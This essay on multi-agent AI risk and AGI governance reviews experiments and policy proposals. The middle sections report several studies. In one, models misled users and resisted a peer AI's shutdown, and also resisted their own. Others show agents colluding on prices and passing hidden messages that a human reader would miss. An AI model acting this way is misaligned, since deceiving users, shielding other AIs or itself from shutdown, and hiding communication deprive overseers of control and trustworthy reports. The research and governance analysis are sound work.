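To study miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. In 40 simulated encounters, this pair failed to clear a path 31 times (77.5%). Copies without this training failed twice (5%).

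The researchers deliberately gave the models opposite habits, so we can't infer from the experiment how often such failures would happen on real roads. But it does show that two competent, well-intentioned systems can be dangerous together. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI gets better at communicating, except where decisions take a fraction of a second or the agents can't exchange messages.

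Conflict and collusion may get worse as AI improves, because a more capable agent can be better at serving its own side. For example, an assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town and cancel all but one at the last minute. This would please its user, but if everyone had such an assistant, the booking system would be useless. Each assistant would already be aligned with its user, so improving that alignment would not help.

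Hammond and colleagues also report tests in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. The best model prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Slight overuse can exhaust a resource quickly. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left each month doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each indefinitely. If each takes 12, there are 80 tonnes in the second month, 40 in the third, and then none. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but they would have the same incentive to take slightly too much.

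In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model play a war game as eight fictional countries. Over 14 turns, the copies chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. All five tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

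The models may have treated the exercise as a game or a piece of fiction, where a player loses nothing by being reckless, so the 95% figure shouldn't be read as the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The results are still a good reason not to assume that AI will be more cautious than people in a crisis. A fairer test would put experienced officials through the same scenarios.

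The evidence for collusion is strongest in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and had instructions to maximise its long-run profit. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could not message each other, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. They set lower prices when their instructions reminded them that lower prices usually bring in more sales. Their written plans suggested that they were partly trying to avoid a price war, like the two shops in the earlier example.

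Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations as one example of collusion in a real market. Economists found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. This software was far simpler than an AGI, so collusion on prices doesn't require superhuman reasoning about another system's code.

AI systems can also hide what they are communicating. *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment in which one model passed confidential financial information to another in a remark that would have seemed harmless to a person. That is a problem for Drexler's controlled channels, because a person may read every message and still miss the hidden meaning.

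### Whether models protect other models

A system of mutual checks also needs AIs that are willing to report a faulty AI or shut it down. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a 2026 test of this by researchers at two University of California campuses. They placed leading models in a fictional company called OpenBrain and gave them jobs, such as decommissioning a server, that would shut down another AI. The models had information about their past dealings with the other AI, but no instruction to protect it.

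*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the version of the study for the ICML machine learning conference, reports that all eight models sometimes misled the user or resisted a peer's shutdown. They protected peers at rates of up to 99%. They did more for a cooperative peer, but also protected one they recognised as uncooperative. The models also tried harder to avoid their own shutdown when another AI was present.

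The 99% figure is the maximum, from one combination of model and situation, so it is weak evidence of typical behaviour. OpenBrain is also the company in *AI 2027*, so some of the models may have recognised the name and continued the story. The result would be more convincing if it also occurred in an ordinary workplace with an unremarkable name.

The researchers are unsure why the models behave like this. According to Fortune (2026), they suggest that the models may be copying how people protect one another in human writing, that they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or that there may be something like solidarity among AIs. A general aversion to harm would also protect people, and an AGI that had not learned from text might lack a habit copied from human writing. Solidarity among AIs would be much more worrying, and the experiment can't rule it out.

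This would disable a safeguard as effectively as the collusion Yudkowsky describes, though it differs in that the other AI offers nothing in return. A developer who uses one AI to oversee another therefore needs to test both whether the overseer can spot a problem and whether it will act on it.

### What small experiments can show about AGIs

A small experiment can show that something is possible. Two GPT-4 agents kept prices high without an agreement, which shows that AIs can collude without being told to. Experiments can also show which conditions make a failure more or less likely, as changing the wording did in the pricing study. Researchers could test Drexler's six conditions in the same way, changing one at a time and counting how often a planted flaw got past the critics.

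Showing that AGIs won't collude is much harder than showing that they can. If 40 runs produce no collusion, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without collusion, and AGIs running an economy might make that many decisions in a second. The runs would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the models didn't recognise a test and behave better because of it.

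Experiments on present models are least informative about Yudkowsky's points 34 and 35. He argues that cooperation changes once AIs can reliably predict one another, so he would expect weaker systems to fail to cooperate. Researchers could measure how close models are to that ability by asking a model to predict what another will do when each gains by cheating, then comparing its accuracy for copies of itself, other models from the same company and models from rival companies. If accuracy rose quickly with each generation, developers would have some warning that they might soon be unable to rely on AIs to check one another.

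## Governing one AGI project or many

AGIs from different developers can check one another, and governments have some control over whether there is more than one developer. They could merge the leading companies into one project, or keep them separate and regulate them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but could concentrate power in very few hands. Separate projects would spread power more widely but would also race more.

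### What a developer gains by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

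A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, at

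*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or stay at complete safety if this is 1 or more. Extra teams make everyone less careful because a team that will probably lose has little to protect by being safe.

The result changes if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. If all the capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer the second team is, because precautions could let that team overtake it. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

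| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Having fewer teams and less enmity usually makes the race safer, and it is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster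 is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private.

The leading developers of 2026 are probably nearest to the bottom row, since public tests give them a rough idea of who is ahead. This is a poor argument against inspections. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and that teams that trust one another could agree to be more careful than they otherwise could be in a race. An inspector could also confirm that a developer takes precautions without publishing how capable its best model is.

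The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single winner and a single moment of danger, so nobody can learn from an earlier failure, and a careless developer never loses customers. It also makes a merger seem to have almost no downside, because a lone team has no reason to take any risk and nothing it later does with a working AI counts as a disaster.

### The case for a single project

A merged American project would have no domestic rival to race against. It could also combine the companies' chips and get further ahead of China, which might give it time to pause for a few months when AI first became dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that the United States should compete hard and then use part of its lead to work on alignment. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that one project would have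 fewer security systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. That would make it harder for terrorists or small states to steal a dangerous model.

Several of these benefits depend on how China responds. It might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, and try harder to steal the American model. Pausing might also be politically difficult for a project created to beat China, however large its lead. Even the security benefit is uncertain, because a very big project has more staff and buildings to protect than a few small projects.

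Competition can also encourage safety work. Companies that want to look more responsible than their rivals may publish safety research and examine one another's systems for faults. If regulators can restrain the worst of the racing between companies, merging their projects would bring less benefit.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards inside the project. Internal auditors would examine how the project manages risk, and a team separate from the risk managers would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The project would also prepare plans for events such as the theft of its model or an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures are sensible for leaders who make honest mistakes, but they offer much less protection against leaders who intend to ignore the auditors.

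### The case for several projects

Forethought tentatively opposes merging AGI projects into one, mainly because a small group might take permanent control. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to earn money, which gives the rest of society access to them, whereas a single project could keep its best system for itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover a *secret loyalty*, where an AI covertly serves one person or group. The government and the project would also depend on each other more, so neither would be much of a check on the other.

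A law could require a merged project to sell access and publish its risk assessments. But that may be a weaker incentive than a company's need for income from sales, because the project might only have to persuade a friendly government to change the law.

Success at alignment makes this problem worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a misaligned AGI might disempower humanity because power is useful for almost any goal, but that an aligned AGI, which does what its operators want, could give them more power than anyone has ever had. They think many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though a technique could in principle reduce one danger without adding to the other. They put more hope in making systems harder to manipulate, in control methods and, above all, in good governance.

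With several projects, rival AGIs could stop one operator from dominating the others, but each additional operator might also try to dominate, or might release a weapon that nobody can defend against. The case for several projects is therefore strongest when the main danger is a monopoly.

A rough calculation shows how the choice between one AGI project and several depends on the risk of AI takeover. Suppose that the chance of takeover is 20% with several projects and 10% if they merge. Suppose also that, if there is no takeover, the chance that some group permanently seizes power is 5% with several projects. If the two outcomes are equally bad, merging is worthwhile as long as it keeps this second chance below about 16%.

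| Takeover risk with several projects | Takeover risk after a merger | Highest acceptable chance of a seizure of power after a merger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 20% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% |

The researchers at Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which helps explain why they prefer several projects. Someone who agrees with Christiano's estimate of about 50% for the fastest route could reasonably accept far more concentration of power. But the assumption that a merger would halve the takeover risk is optimistic, because a merger that provoked China into racing might not reduce the risk at all.

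Forethought accepts that its conclusion could easily be wrong. Securing several projects may be impossible even if securing one is not, or regulators may be unable to stop companies from racing. But Forethought expects that a merger can be avoided. Training costs may reduce the number of developers, but two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train.

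Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is designed and run matters more than the number of projects, and I find this more convincing than its verdict. A central project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then give many private companies access to models close to the best, which they could adapt and sell. Alternatively, separate companies might need approval from a central body before training a much more capable system. A government might also limit the leading company's advantage by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, but capable models would then be in more places from which someone could steal them.

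### Whether a country gains by racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) appeal only to self-interest in replying to a government that thinks it must race, whatever the dangers, because a rival that builds AGI first could dominate it. They score each outcome for one of two countries, first as supporters of racing see it and then in light of the paper's arguments.

| Outcome | Score according to supporters of racing | Final score |
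|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

With the original scores, a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would prefer that neither did. With the final scores, a country does best by holding back if its rival also holds back, so it needs to be confident that its rival will.

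The score for both racing falls because even the winner would face several dangers. Alignment would address an AI takeover, but not misuse, a preventive war, a series of shocks that society couldn't absorb, or a gradual transfer of power to AI. Racing also damages the safety research meant to make it tolerable. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Legislation and public debate also don't speed up just because AI does.

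The score for racing alone falls because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. The rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally rated at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 is enough to withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

Finally, the score for both holding back rises from 3 to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation. Without this increase, the scores are 3, 3, 1 and 0, and racing is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. The argument against racing therefore holds only if cooperation is feasible and its benefits are large.

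Even with the final scores, holding back makes sense for a country only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. If the probability of that is *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. The one-third threshold is just an illustration, because only the order of the scores is meaningful. Verification matters so much because it can raise *p* by showing each side what the other is doing, without either having to trust the other.

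Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still doubted, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China was racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. This is fairly good evidence about public behaviour, but a secret programme would be hard to see.

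### Four ways to govern several AGIs

The Millennium Project's survey compared possible international bodies. The table compares broader strategies, two of which could work without any new body at all.

| Arrangement | Who must take part | What they check | If one developer stays outside | If open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A merged or international project | The United States, its allies and the countries that supply chip-making equipment | Whether anyone trains advanced models elsewhere | The project has a rival again and less time to be careful | The project loses its monopoly |
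| Common standards and testing | The leading developers, and governments able to enforce the results | Each model's dangerous abilities, conduct and security | It saves time and money, unless customers or the law shut it out | Tests before release still help, but nobody can recall a model |
| Deterrence between states | States able to find and damage one another's projects | Rivals' progress, through spying | The state that hosts it becomes a target | There are too many targets |
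| A treaty with verification | The United States and China, then other countries with large data centres | Chips, data centres and large training runs | Members must make staying outside cost more than it gains | Inspectors of large data centres miss models that run on small ones |

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed plan for a merged or international project, "Intelsat for AGI". It is named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban advanced training runs outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

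The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what to align the AI with or whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders, so four of the other founders could block them. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country would have access to the off-switches. Each founder would keep part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it without six of them. But the model has to be decrypted to run, so a government that seized the data centres at the right moment might get round this protection.

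Other countries that agreed not to train advanced models would get cheap access, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all trade related to AI. These terms give outsiders a reason to cooperate, but losing that trade would not be much of a threat to a country with a good open-weight model of its own. Forethought would encourage China to join but does not expect the United States to accept China as a founder, so the result could be one Western AGI and one Chinese one.

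**Common standards and testing.** This is the only one of the four that assumes several independent developers. A shared body could test each company's model for the same dangers and tell every company about incidents. It would also need to test models together, because two systems that are safe separately may still collude or fail to coordinate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that rivals could collaborate on some of the underlying research, for example on preventing misuse.

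In the race model, an enforced safety minimum would stop a team from gaining an advantage by going below it. A voluntary standard would have much less effect, because a team that ignored it could still win. Voluntary standards are useful early on for finding out what good tests look like, but governments would have to make them binding before competitive pressure became severe.

**Deterrence between states.** In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy they call mutually assured AI malfunction. If a state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project secretly, launch open cyberattacks on it or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every state could expect this, none would try. This is attractive because rivals wouldn't have to trust one another or agree on a treaty, and no single AGI could easily become dominant.

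The strategy would not make any existing AGI safer, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would be stable. If projects became secure enough to resist hacking and sabotage, states could attack them only with missiles. A state might also bomb the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the real project. And as algorithms improved, developers would eventually stop needing large data centres that rivals could target.

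Timing is a further problem for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. They think a state might take that risk once its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. The threat of war would then be least believable when it could still prevent a project from starting, and most believable when war was most likely. Racing without deterrence is dangerous too. AI might help a state locate its enemy's nuclear submarines, and faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not say which course had the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

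A treaty with verification could limit how capable AGIs become, or set safety rules and let several developers compete within them. Either way, members need to be able to detect and punish cheating. Detection is easier than punishment, at least while advanced training still needs large data centres, although inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for punishment beyond severe economic sanctions, which a country might well accept if it expected AGI to give it control of the world.

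Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. If courts accepted this argument, citizens might be able to press their governments to act without waiting for a new treaty. But the duty would not give one country a way to inspect another, and governments could disagree about which regulations satisfied it.

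A treaty could also wait for an agreed trigger. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) outlines a convention that would begin when AI passed certain ability thresholds. The United States would then pause advanced development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month might be enough if officials had prepared a text beforehand, as they had for the 1963 nuclear test ban, but it would be too short to design and install an inspection system.

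### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States. American leadership would make it easier to include the three leading developers, which are all American or American-owned. It would probably also make it harder to persuade China to accept the body's findings.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call is a modest first test of the standards approach, because one of the three leading developers is outside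 it and the signatories can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering disclosure of risks and incidents and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The United States and China belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the governments that the Paris Call did not. For now it is a plan for negotiations, with no agreed text.

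Druzin and colleagues identify only one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

American policy has mostly been competitive. In September, President Trump refused to slow down, and three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Since 19 November, companies have needed a US licence to use advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms. This partly reverses the loosening that Rendall and colleagues took as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes strong AI legislation more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.

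China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements are some evidence that Chinese officials would discuss the danger, but not that China would admit foreign inspectors, which it has not offered to do.

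### Which arrangements could be ready in time

Common testing could start soonest. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the signatories of the Paris Call could begin sharing incident reports without a new law. If a basic system took two years to set up, the chance of transformative AI arriving before it was ready would be less than 10%, based on Ord's forecast. Making the tests compulsory would take longer, particularly in the United States, but companies and testers could keep improving them while legislators debated.

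Deterrence needs no institution, and the major powers can already attack one another's computer networks. But they have no shared understanding of which projects would provoke an attack. Governments could prepare clear warnings and set up direct lines to one another within a couple of years, and these would be useful even to governments that rejected the rest of the strategy. I would not rely on deterrence to delay a project for long.

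An international project would probably take longer. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* records that negotiations on Intelsat's permanent agreements began in 1969 and the agreements took effect in 1973. If an AGI agreement also took four years, Ord's forecast implies a roughly 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive first, and Kokotajlo's March forecast implies about an even chance. An interim agreement between a few allies could be quicker, but they would first have to persuade the United States to share control of AGI development, which it currently leads. Forethought admits that many of the threats the allies might use to persuade it are far from likely today.

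A treaty with inspections would take the longest. As calculated earlier, a seven-year task has about a 29% chance of finishing too late on Ord's dates and 63% on Kokotajlo's. But much of the work could start before a treaty is signed. Governments could train inspectors and test monitoring hardware on their own data centres from 2027. If a frightening incident then made the US and China willing to sign, the remaining delay might be only months.
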